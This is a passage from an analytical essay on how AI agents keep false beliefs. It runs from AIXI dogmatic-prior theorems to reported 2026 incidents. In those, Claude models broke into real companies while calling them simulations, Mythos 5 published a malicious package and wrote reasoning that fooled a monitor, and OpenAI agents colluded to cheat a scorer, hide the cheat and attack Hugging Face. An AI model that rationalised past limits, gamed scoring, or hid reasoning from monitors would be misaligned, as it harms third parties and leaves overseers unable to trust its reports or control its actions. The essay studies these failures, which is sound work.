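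Let π be the policy in question, and let ξ be AIXI's ordinary prior, treated as one big mixture of environments. Leike and Hutter define a further environment, ν. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν behaves just like ξ. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays 0 for ever after, which they call hell. They then pick a small number ε and build a new prior in which ν has weight 1/2 and ξ has weight ε/2. (The weights may add up to less than 1.) The argument takes three steps:

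- While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations. No evidence favours either, so after rescaling ν keeps a probability of 1/(1+ε) and ξ keeps ε/(1+ε).
- If the agent departs from π, it expects nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it expects at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε.
- If it carries on with π, it expects whatever π is worth in ξ. As long as that is more than ε, following π is the only best action.

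This is the dogmatic prior. The theorem that AIXI keeps following the policy π requires that a program can compute π, that the agent has followed π so far, and that the agent still expects π to be worth more than ε. The proof also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, and that its discounted future rewards add up to a finite amount. If π starts to look nearly worthless, the agent may abandon it, since it then has little left to lose.

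Agent D gave the true state zero probability. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can be much less extreme. With ε = 0.1, it gives hell a probability of about 91 percent and everything else 9 percent. Evidence could correct an error of that size, but the agent never runs the test that would provide it because it believes the test would be ruinous.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can hold it to a policy that gets every third digit right, while random guessing would get half of them. In another, the agent chooses among slot machines and can get stuck on any machine that pays anything at all. The agent's predictions about its own future rewards still converge to the truth, but it stays wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. A developer who checked only those predictions would therefore find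 no error.

Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior unnatural, but they also report that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. By one common measure, the dogmatic prior is not far from an ordinary one. The prior depends on the programming language in which the agent describes environments, and running the ordinary language on the dogmatic one takes at most about −log₂ ε bits of extra code, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The construction also doesn't depend on one peculiar environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof by giving every environment its own twin, which behaves the same while the agent follows π but sends it to hell if it deviates, and weighting the twins much more heavily than the originals.

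One exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward, since the threat of receiving zero reward forever after can't deter it. Another is an agent that considers only ergodic environments, where every state can be reached from every other, provided it looks further and further ahead as time goes on. No mistake in such an environment can trap the agent at zero reward forever. The theorem shows what a prior can do, but gives no estimate of how often training produces one like this. It does rule out the general claim that enough reasoning power corrects false beliefs, since AIXI has as much reasoning power as the theory allows.

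### Training data without the failures

Real agents learn from recorded experience, and the recording method can leave out the cases that would refute a belief. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies agents with a component, the generator, that proposes future situations to aim for. The agent estimates how hard each target is to reach and plans a route through the promising ones. Generators inevitably propose some targets that can't be reached.

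Zhao and colleagues built a grid game called SwordShieldMonster to study this. The agent crosses a field of deadly lava, collects a sword and a shield, and then defeats a monster. It can't put either item down. Some of the targets a planner's generator proposes are impossible from anywhere, such as a picture of the game with no agent in it. Others are real situations that the agent can no longer reach, such as standing at a certain spot without the sword when it already has the sword. In one of the planners they tested, about 3 percent of the generator's targets were of the first kind and about 5 percent were of the second.

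Even small rates like those can matter, because a planner favors the targets it rates highest, and it can rate an impossible shortcut very highly. Some planners also chain several targets together, and a single impossible target makes the whole chain fail. At a combined rate of 8 percent, a chain of five independently proposed targets would contain at least one impossible target about a third of the time.

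The cause is a popular training technique called hindsight relabelling. When an agent aims for one place and ends up in another, the training program records the second place as the target. This turns a failed attempt into a successful example of reaching somewhere else, and the agent learns faster. But if all its examples come from places it did reach, it never trains on an unreachable target, and its estimates for such targets are guesses. Zhao and colleagues argue that more training of the same kind won't fix this, which makes sense, because the new examples would also leave out unreachable targets.

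Their remedy is an additional component that learns to predict how many steps away a target is. At each training step, it sets its estimate to one plus the estimate for the next situation. The estimate is zero when the agent reaches the target, and infinite if the episode ends somewhere else. The estimate for an impossible target keeps climbing, so the agent learns to reject that target. The component also has to train on the missing cases, so only half of its examples come from within a single episode. A quarter pair a situation with a target from another episode of the same task, and a quarter use targets taken directly from the generator.

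The researchers trained agents for 1.5 million steps on 50 levels and tested them on new levels of four difficulties, with 20 independent runs. The added component significantly reduced errors about impossible targets and the number of plans that relied on them, and the agents did better on the new levels. It also helped a second type of planner, in a second environment, and an older method in which the agent learns from imagined next steps. All the environments were small and controlled because the researchers needed to compute the right answer to count the mistakes.

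The earlier abstract *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making* describes such errors as false beliefs that the agent cannot properly reject. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, defines "delusions" in nearly the same way. The word "belief" fits these agents better than the CoinRun agent because they hold an explicit estimate of what they can reach and use it to choose where to go. Correcting that estimate improves their behaviour while the goal of beating the monster stays the same. Zhao and colleagues also class goal misgeneralization itself as a delusional behaviour, but their experiments don't include the CoinRun agent, so they give no new reason to attribute its error to a false belief.

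### Corrections that don't last

Even when an agent receives evidence against a false belief and responds to it, the effect may not last. In many deployed systems, the neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the system is in use. Such a system can respond to new facts only through its context, the text or other input it can take into account at that moment. If a user tells a language model that the reward has moved to the lever, the model can act on this for the rest of the conversation. But the next conversation starts from the same weights without the user's correction, so the old belief returns.

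If an agent keeps restarting from its original beliefs, a false belief can survive any amount of evidence. Agent A needs four observations that each favour the lever by 2:1 before it switches. If A restarts after every three, it never switches. Over a thousand restarts, A would see 3,000 observations favouring the lever, which together are overwhelming evidence, but it would still follow the sign every time.

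A developer can make evidence available to the system for longer by letting it save notes and read them later, or by training it again on what happened. With notes, correction depends on whether they record the right facts and whether the system reads them. A fixed network also responds to its context only in ways it learned in training. The CoinRun agent is the extreme case because it has no memory and can't respond to earlier observations at all.

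### The trouble with more exploration

If agents keep false beliefs because they don't explore, the natural remedy is to make them explore more. Thompson sampling is a well-known way to do this. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it thinks each is, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. In the two-option example, an agent that has seen one failure would try the second option again on about a quarter of its steps, so it can't abandon that option for good. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, about one draw in eleven would come from the ordinary prior, so the agent would sooner or later leave π and learn that hell was imaginary. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends Thompson sampling as a way to relieve AIXI's problem.

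But some actions really do lead to permanent disaster. Cohen and colleagues study agents that are "asymptotically optimal", which means that in every computable environment they eventually do about as well as any agent could from the same position. Even an agent trapped in a pit can meet this standard, by doing as well as possible inside the pit. Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action brings near-maximal reward for ever, which they call the No Heaven Assumption. They prove that, for any given event, an agent that meets the strong version of the standard will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. A slightly weaker result holds for agents that meet the standard only on average over time, as the Thompson sampling agent does.

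The proof shows that an agent must keep trying every course of action forever to be optimal in every computable environment. If the agent has tried some course of action *n* times and decides never to try it again, there is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which the next try leads to maximal reward forever. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further try. If each try of some dangerous action carries a 1 percent chance of destruction, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 tries and a less than 1 percent chance of surviving 500.

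One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. He was right not to test it, and AIXI behaves the same way under a dogmatic prior, though his belief was true and AIXI's is false. Neither can test the belief without taking the risk, so an observer who sees only that an agent refuses to try something can't tell whether it is being prudent or dogmatic. Cohen and colleagues accordingly describe it as reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, while Leike and Hutter treat this as the reason a bad prior's errors last.

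The result applies to agents that must succeed in every computable environment. A developer can settle for less, so it doesn't rule out all exploration. Cohen and colleagues list more cautious methods, such as exploring in a simulator or taking only actions that the agent can probably undo. These would let the greedy agent correct its false belief, since it risks only a few lost rewards by exploring. They are less help against a dogmatic prior, because an agent with that prior falsely believes that any departure from its policy is irreversible.

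The remaining option is to get evidence from someone else. Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. Instead, it occasionally lets a mentor act and observes the results, doing so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and its reliance on the mentor falls to zero. In a simple dangerous environment with a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. But the guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so if the mentor never pulls the lever either, Mentee may keep believing the sign.

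## Can a capable model meet contrary evidence and keep its false belief?

The agents in the last section mostly kept their false beliefs because contrary evidence never arrived or did not last. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude language models held a false belief about whether the computers they were breaking into were part of an exercise. They received evidence against it for hours but carried on as if it pointed the other way, even though they could often read it correctly when researchers showed it to them piece by piece.

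### Three break-ins

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into another company during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six of those runs, in which Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine on a made-up network and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where to look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises.

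In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic rated this the most serious impact of the three. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never made it stop.

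Anthropic's July account is not quite consistent about why Opus 4.7 kept going after it recognised a real system. It reports that in two of the four runs, the model rationalised that the real company must be part of the exercise. Elsewhere it implies that the model assumed this whenever it recognised a real system and continued, which would cover all four runs. A model that made this assumption had a false belief about permission. If it knew the target was real and carried on without giving any reason, that looks much more like a wrong goal.

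Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the environment was staged, because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and because the systems gave the year as 2026. When automated scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were scripted too.

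The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, lost contact with its assigned target and looked for other targets. It scanned about 9,000 and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

### How a belief absorbs the evidence against it

The prompt gave all three models a good reason to start confident. Exercises of this kind often contain realistic details, so a realistic-looking company is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. But a strong prior alone would not have kept the models confident for long, as the following calculation shows. Its numbers are illustrative, not taken from the transcripts.

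Suppose a model starts out 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation. It then sees signs that it is on the real internet, such as a valid certificate or a well-known website at its usual address. Each sign is five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, so four independent signs multiply the odds by 5⁴, or 625. The odds that the model is on the real internet rise from 1:99 to 625:99, a probability of 86 percent.

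The model could distinguish an ordinary simulation from an elaborate one that copies the internet faithfully. It would be just as likely to see every sign in the elaborate simulation as on the real internet.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After four signs | After any number of further signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 94% | 2.4% | approaches 0% |
| Elaborate simulation | 5% | 81.3% | approaches 83.3% |
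| Real internet | 1% | 16.3% | approaches 16.7% |

The evidence has changed the model's belief about which simulation it is in, but little else. The signs it sees are equally likely in the elaborate simulation and on the real internet, so the likelihood ratio is 1:1 and the odds stay at five to one however many signs come in. The dog that always jumped the barrier also kept its false belief, but it did so by avoiding the evidence, while this model sees plenty of it.

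The 5 percent prior for the elaborate simulation is hard to justify, because a working copy of the internet, complete with payment companies and email providers, would be enormously expensive to build for one exercise. If the model lowered that prior to 1 in 10,000 and moved the rest to the ordinary simulation, the probability of the real internet would be 86 percent after four signs and 98 percent after six. So the false belief survives only if the elaborate simulation gets a high prior. A reasoner who thinks of that hypothesis after seeing the contrary evidence can easily set its prior too high, because by then it seems to explain so much.

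This is close to what the research model wrote. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) testing whether the internet was real, and decided it was inside a sealed replica. Mythos 5 similarly wrote of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment" after finding several real web addresses.

Mythos 5 also treated some true facts as evidence of a simulation. A language model's sense of the date comes from training data that ends some time before the model is used, so the correct date can look like the future. In a later test, one model argued that the year was 2025 and that certificates from 2026 must therefore be fake. Its belief about the year was outdated in the strict sense, and it supported a second false belief.

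Training may also have supplied part of the prior. Many training environments really are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards that conclusion when they are unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the correct grounds that the website or application was fake. If such training did contribute to the prior, the belief would also be outdated, like a belief that the coin is always at the end of the level. However, this behaviour became rarer during training, so there is no sign that training was steadily rewarding it.

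### What the belief was doing

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, and it thought it was arguably reasonable for a model that had been told it had no internet access to mistake what it found for a simulation. This reading attributes the conduct to a false belief. But Anthropic also wrote in the same post that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour regardless of what it believed about its environment, which implies that the belief did not fully excuse the conduct.

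The criticism makes sense if we treat the belief as a matter of degree. Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *H* the harm if it is, and *V* the value of the flag if it isn't. Going ahead is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) × *V* is greater than *p* × *H*. At *p* = 5 percent, *H* must be less than 19 times *V*. But the flag is worth a point on a test, and the harm is an attack on strangers' computers. So a model that admits a 5 percent chance and carries on must either give the harm very little weight or not be acting on the probability it states.

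When researchers replayed one of Mythos 5's runs up to an early point and asked about the chance of harm, the model said 5 percent. When they then asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5 percent "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1 and 2 percent or less, though it had seen nothing new. This was typical. When the model conceded some chance of harm and had to justify continuing, it went back to expressing certainty in 56 percent of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7 percent. The model seems to have adjusted its stated belief to suit an action it had already chosen.

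These replays come from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), in which Anthropic withdrew much of its July interpretation. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now described two faults. One was biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

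To check whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run separately, without the history. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled only three results that way, about 1 percent. It attributed 72 percent to the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. The comparison is a little unfair because the model in the run had read a prompt that ruled out internet access, which a careful reasoner would take into account, and the fresh copies had not. Still, Mythos 5 hardly ever wrote something like "this looks real, though I still think it's a simulation", which a careful reasoner could have done even with that prompt.

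Its answers also moved in the wrong direction over time. Shortly after it settled on the PyPI plan, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88 percent of replays. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15 percent, and it was near zero when the package went online around action 1,400, although signs of the real internet had been piling up throughout. It recovered to about 40 percent after the second of two points at which the system condensed the model's history into a summary. (The first had the opposite effect, so wiping the slate isn't a dependable cure.)

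### Changing the evidence and replaying the run

The researchers next edited the evidence just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. When they added signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model's output acknowledged that it was, or might be, real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. The model went ahead with the attack in about 45 percent of replays with or without those signs. If it had attacked only because it believed nothing was real, the added signs should have made it attack less often.

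Yet when the output stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This response is logically odd, because a simulation could print such a line as easily as any other. The line may have worked more because it was explicit than because of how likely it was to appear on a live machine or in a simulation.

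A reminder about which systems were in scope had a similar effect, but it wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 55 percent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40 percent when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

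The research model's decision to stop had been the most encouraging part of the July account, but in replays from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Its belief about whether the company was real still affected what it did. It never backed off when the real company name was replaced with a fictitious one, and it always did when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the company was real. Another replay shows why the false belief was useful to the model, which had an impossible task and no way to give up. When the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it attacked nobody, but it always began searching for another target that might be simulated. When they offered it a way to give up without penalty, it accepted every time within four turns of losing its original target.

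Opus 4.7 is a simpler case. In replays it agreed 89 percent of the time that the company was real, and said 75 percent of the time that it was authorised to be there. As one would expect, proof that the company had existed for years made no difference. The model acted against the target in about 69 percent of unedited replays and 67 percent of those with the proof. A banner forbidding access cut this to 23 percent, nearly all of it read-only, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's false belief was about permission, and the missing fact corrected it, much as one sentence from Alice would correct her scheduling system. The belief was also very shallow. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, the model always conceded that nobody had, though it raised the matter unprompted in only 1.5 percent of replays.

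In a fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command failed. It tried to abort seven more times over the run, and in the meantime broke into a third party's systems. In 87 percent of its reasoning passages, the model treated the machines as part of the exercise, though it never called its surroundings simulated. This side hypothesis differed from a belief in simulation but served the same purpose.

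Training results also connect the belief to the drive to finish. Anthropic built some training environments where a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. It left these out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. It compared the released model with a version trained from the same midway checkpoint on more of these environments. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the version with more of these environments 2.8. Teaching a model that it is allowed to fail appears to make it judge evidence better, which is hard to explain if the problem was only a false belief.

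### Whether the model secretly knew

Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos 5 knew the truth all along and wrote "simulation" as a cover. The researchers used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. Of 234 actions where the written reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 had an internal signal that it was real. The tool's output is sometimes false, and the researchers consider this result weak evidence. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that its answer was a private note (27 percent versus 13 percent). The researchers found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

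The stated belief was persuasive, whatever its source. A monitoring model that reads transcripts for sabotage and recklessness would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning made it appear that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. A human reviewer would have had the same text to rely on, and in July Anthropic had largely taken that text at face value.

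Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose own models misbehaved, and other language models did much of the grading. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. It also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate for an initial eight weeks with access to staff and further transcripts. METR's report on Anthropic of 5 November 2026 is separate from this investigation of the break-ins, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has since listed further cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and rates them much less severe.

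### The same behaviour in a British test

A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in late July provides an outside check on Mythos 5. AISI found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately switched on internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain the incident.

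Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the situation. The model again often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The second finding is harder to explain by a false belief, unless the model uses one belief to answer questions and another to guide its actions.

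The researchers also edited the summary the model was working from so that it described the target as a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not lower the attack rate. In Anthropic's replays, by contrast, one blunt line stopped the PyPI attack. The position of the statement might explain some of the difference, since a fact in a summary comes earlier in the context than a fact in the latest output, but the scenarios also differed in other ways. The newspaper adds that the model's mistaken justifications all erred in the same direction, and that it never wrongly argued that a target was real. A strong prior could produce the same pattern, so this alone doesn't prove that the model was arguing for what suited it.

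The people in all such reruns really are simulated, so a model that says so is correct, and the researchers can fault only its reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it thinks it is in a simulation. That seems right, because in the summer's events models said the same thing about real companies.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, while three other models did so between 0 and 13 percent of the time. The evidence in the transcript therefore didn't force the conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in models from several companies. The replays don't show whether newer models are better at correcting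 themselves in general.

### Beliefs that researchers implant

Nobody controlled what the models in these incidents believed, but researchers can implant a chosen belief in a model. They usually do this through synthetic document finetuning, which means training the model on many invented documents that treat a false claim as true. *Believe It or Not* examines how deeply models come to believe such claims and what makes the implanting succeed.

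One experiment in *Believe It or Not* (2025) started with deliberately bad documents that contradicted the invented world, mentioned the false claim only vaguely and contained leftover placeholders instead of names. Claude then revised them, concentrating on a different feature each time. Making the documents agree with the invented world and state the claim directly did the most to implant it. Realism and the apparent credibility of the sources mattered much less. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, especially when the model was tested with highly technical descriptions. So repetition and consistency can implant a false claim even when its sources don't seem reliable. Mythos 5 repeated a consistent story about a simulation to itself over more than a thousand actions, but this happened in its context rather than in its training, so the similarity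 may be superficial.

A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trains a model to treat whatever appears in a marked part of its prompt as true, using about 200 to 500 invented documents for each fact. It compares this model with 25 others that each learned a single false fact from 10,000 documents. The first model believes its prompt more firmly than an ordinary model told the same thing, but its belief gives way when someone pushes back over several turns of conversation. The beliefs of the 25 document-trained models hold up better under that pressure.

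By that ordering, a belief that comes from an ordinary prompt should be the easiest to dislodge. Opus 4.7's belief about its permission fits, since the model gave it up after one pointed question. Mythos 5 also got the idea of a simulation from its prompt, possibly with some help from training, but it kept the belief when challenged. Mythos 5 needed the belief to continue the task, which explains the difference better than the depth of the belief does.

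## What happens when agents are wrong about how they will be scored?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. The agents mainly wanted to get past a check on their work that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI never ran. The Claude models had kept a false belief despite growing evidence against it, but OpenAI's agents never saw the one result that would have corrected theirs.

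### A cheat that would probably have worked

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can break into software. Each task names a program and one flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a flag, as in Anthropic's exercises, and submit it. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the named flaw doesn't give access to the flag.

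OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for others. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

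Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Within four hours, another agent, whose task was possible, had retrieved its real flag and confirmed it matched the one worked out by this method. The agents could then produce the right answer to every task. But they believed the scorer would also read each agent's transcript, the record of what it had done, and reject a flag that the agent hadn't obtained through the named flaw.

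Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. If so, any agent could have passed by submitting the derived flag. Cotra says more definitely in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* that the cheat "would have totally worked". The investigators don't report a score that would confirm this. They didn't closely study what agents submitted, and the main organisers of the attack had all stopped running by early 12 July, probably because something outside the test shut them down before they could submit.

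### Why the agents expected a check

The agents' belief was reasonable. The task instructions told them to use only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a model would examine their transcripts. According to Cotra, they found public versions of the scorer that supported this conclusion. A careful tester might well add such a check. But the agents wrongly assumed that OpenAI had set up its copy of the test as the paper described. Their belief resembles an outdated one, except that it was true of a different scorer rather than an earlier one.

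The agents also concluded that the scorer would look for the first place the flag appeared in a transcript, and that an agent that had seen the derived flag would therefore fail even if it later obtained the flag properly. They called such agents "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the derived flag, even though that answer would probably have let them pass.

The agents also assumed, with less justification, that the scorer would read their actions but not their written reasoning. They discussed the cheating openly in that reasoning, so a scorer with the full transcript would have found both the cheat and the plan to disguise it. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents assumed this. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading it, or they may have got the idea from the paper.

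### Why no agent found out

Submitting an answer ended the run, so an agent that submitted the derived flag and passed would never learn that it had passed and couldn't tell the others. The agents still on the message board hadn't yet submitted an answer. They were in the same position as agent E, which never saw what the lever would have given it.

Agents also passed the belief on to one another. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and told it that the flag was known but the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning that it checked how an agent had got the flag. The newcomer, PHASEONE[big], then organised hundreds of agents to look for ways around the check. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. An agent arriving later could take so many others acting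 on the belief as strong confirmation, even though many agents repeating one reading of a paper provide little more evidence than the paper itself.

Some agents did try to get evidence about the scorer. Just before submitting, they arranged for information about it to reach the board after their runs ended. The first successful reports showed only that something had read the flag. Any scorer has to read the flag, so these reports gave almost no evidence about whether the scorer also read the transcript (a likelihood ratio of about 1:1). A later report revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The agents also hoped to learn whether a submission had passed, but the investigators describe no case in which they found out.

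One or two reported passes would probably have been enough to correct the agent's belief about the scorer. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that the scorer checks transcripts, and that a scorer that checks them would miss this cheat one time in fifty. If the scorer doesn't check them, the derived flag always passes. One reported pass would then cut the agent's confidence to 28 percent, and a second would cut it to less than 1 percent.

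The same agents gave up other false beliefs when they could see the results. Their machines sometimes restarted unexpectedly, and they first blamed memory errors, but that theory lost support after many agents reported restarts without heavy memory use. Another agent predicted when the next restarts would come, and others quickly showed that it was wrong. PHASEONE[big] hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, but seemed to lose interest when the agents it sent to look found no connection. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget. These cases suggest that the belief about the scorer lasted because the agents lacked evidence, not because they were unable to change their minds.

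### What agent 49903 believed

Agent 49903's reasoning shows that it had not worked out that there was no check, although it chose a simple submission over a more elaborate cheat.

Agent 49903 had first proposed the experiments on the scorer. Near the end of its own run, it prepared to test a second cheat that might have worked without the derived flag, but it dropped the plan minutes before submitting. It reasoned that the second cheat "would fail strict judge" as well, because it didn't use the named flaw either. If the scorer checked only the flag, the derived flag would probably pass already, so the second cheat could help only if the derived flag was wrong.

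The agent was more than 90 percent sure of its evidence that it had derived the flag correctly, but not that the scorer would accept the flag. It put the chance that the second cheat would help at less than 5 percent, and the risk that it would spoil the submission at perhaps more than 20 percent. A strict scorer would reject both cheats, so the simple submission was the better choice whether 49903 thought a strict scorer was 10 percent or 90 percent likely. If it did submit the derived flag, as its reasoning implies, it probably passed without ever holding the true belief about how it would be scored.

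Cotra says in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that 49903 "chickened out". She explains its reasoning much as above, but the phrase suggests a loss of nerve, and the agent's numbers are reason enough to drop the test. She is right in one respect, though, because the published lines consider only the agent's own chance of passing and don't mention what the other agents would have learned from the experiment.

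### Separating the belief from the goal

A simple calculation shows what the false belief contributed. Take an agent that has an impossible task, the derived flag and plenty of budget left. Let *c* be the probability it gives to a transcript check, *d* the chance that attacking Hugging Face would reveal a way past the check, and *V* the value it puts on a pass. Let *H* be the harm of the attack and *w* the weight the agent gives to harm. Its options are worth:

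- (1 − *c*) × *V* if it submits the derived flag now;
- (1 − *c*) × *V* + *c* × *d* × *V* − *w* × *H* if it attacks first and submits afterwards.

The attack is worthwhile to the agent only if *c* × *d* × *V* is greater than *w* × *H*. Correcting the belief sets *c* to zero, so the attack has no benefit, however little the agent cares about harm. Correcting the goal instead raises *w*, and a high enough *w* rules out the attack whatever the agent believes about the scorer.

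Even a mild suspicion of a check can be enough to make an agent attack. If *d* is 2 percent and *c* is 95 percent, the agent attacks if it counts the harm as less than 1.9 percent of the value of a pass. If *c* is 10 percent, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent. An agent that gives the harm no weight attacks in both cases, so OpenAI could not have relied on making its agents merely less confident.

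The goal also determines what the agent does once it learns the truth:

| | Wants a pass by any means | Wants to do the task as OpenAI set it |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the scorer checks transcripts | looks for a way to hide the cheat, and may attack others to find one | reports that the task is impossible |
| Knows there is no such check | submits the derived flag | reports that the task is impossible |

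If these agents had known how they would be scored, they could have cheated within hours and would have lost their main reason to attack Hugging Face. But they would still have tried to pass by any means, and OpenAI would have received passing scores for impossible tasks. OpenAI had instructed them to use only the named flaw, which showed what it wanted whether or not a scorer enforced it. The agents treated that instruction as a warning about how they might get caught.

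The agents also did not think they had permission. The investigators searched a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that believed the Hugging Face attack was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had claimed to have authorisation, and a note from the operator stopped it. OpenAI's agents already had the equivalent of that note in their instructions. A few agents did hold back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

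The disregard for limits also appeared before this belief could have caused it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that tried to break through its internet restriction on 8 May because it could not finish a spreadsheet task offline. The task was unrelated to ExploitGym's scorer. The agent may have wanted to do the spreadsheet honestly, so the case is better evidence of indifference to limits than of a wish to cheat. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

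### The evidence about motives

The claim that a true belief would have removed the main reason for the attack depends on what that reason was. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their written reasoning as they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

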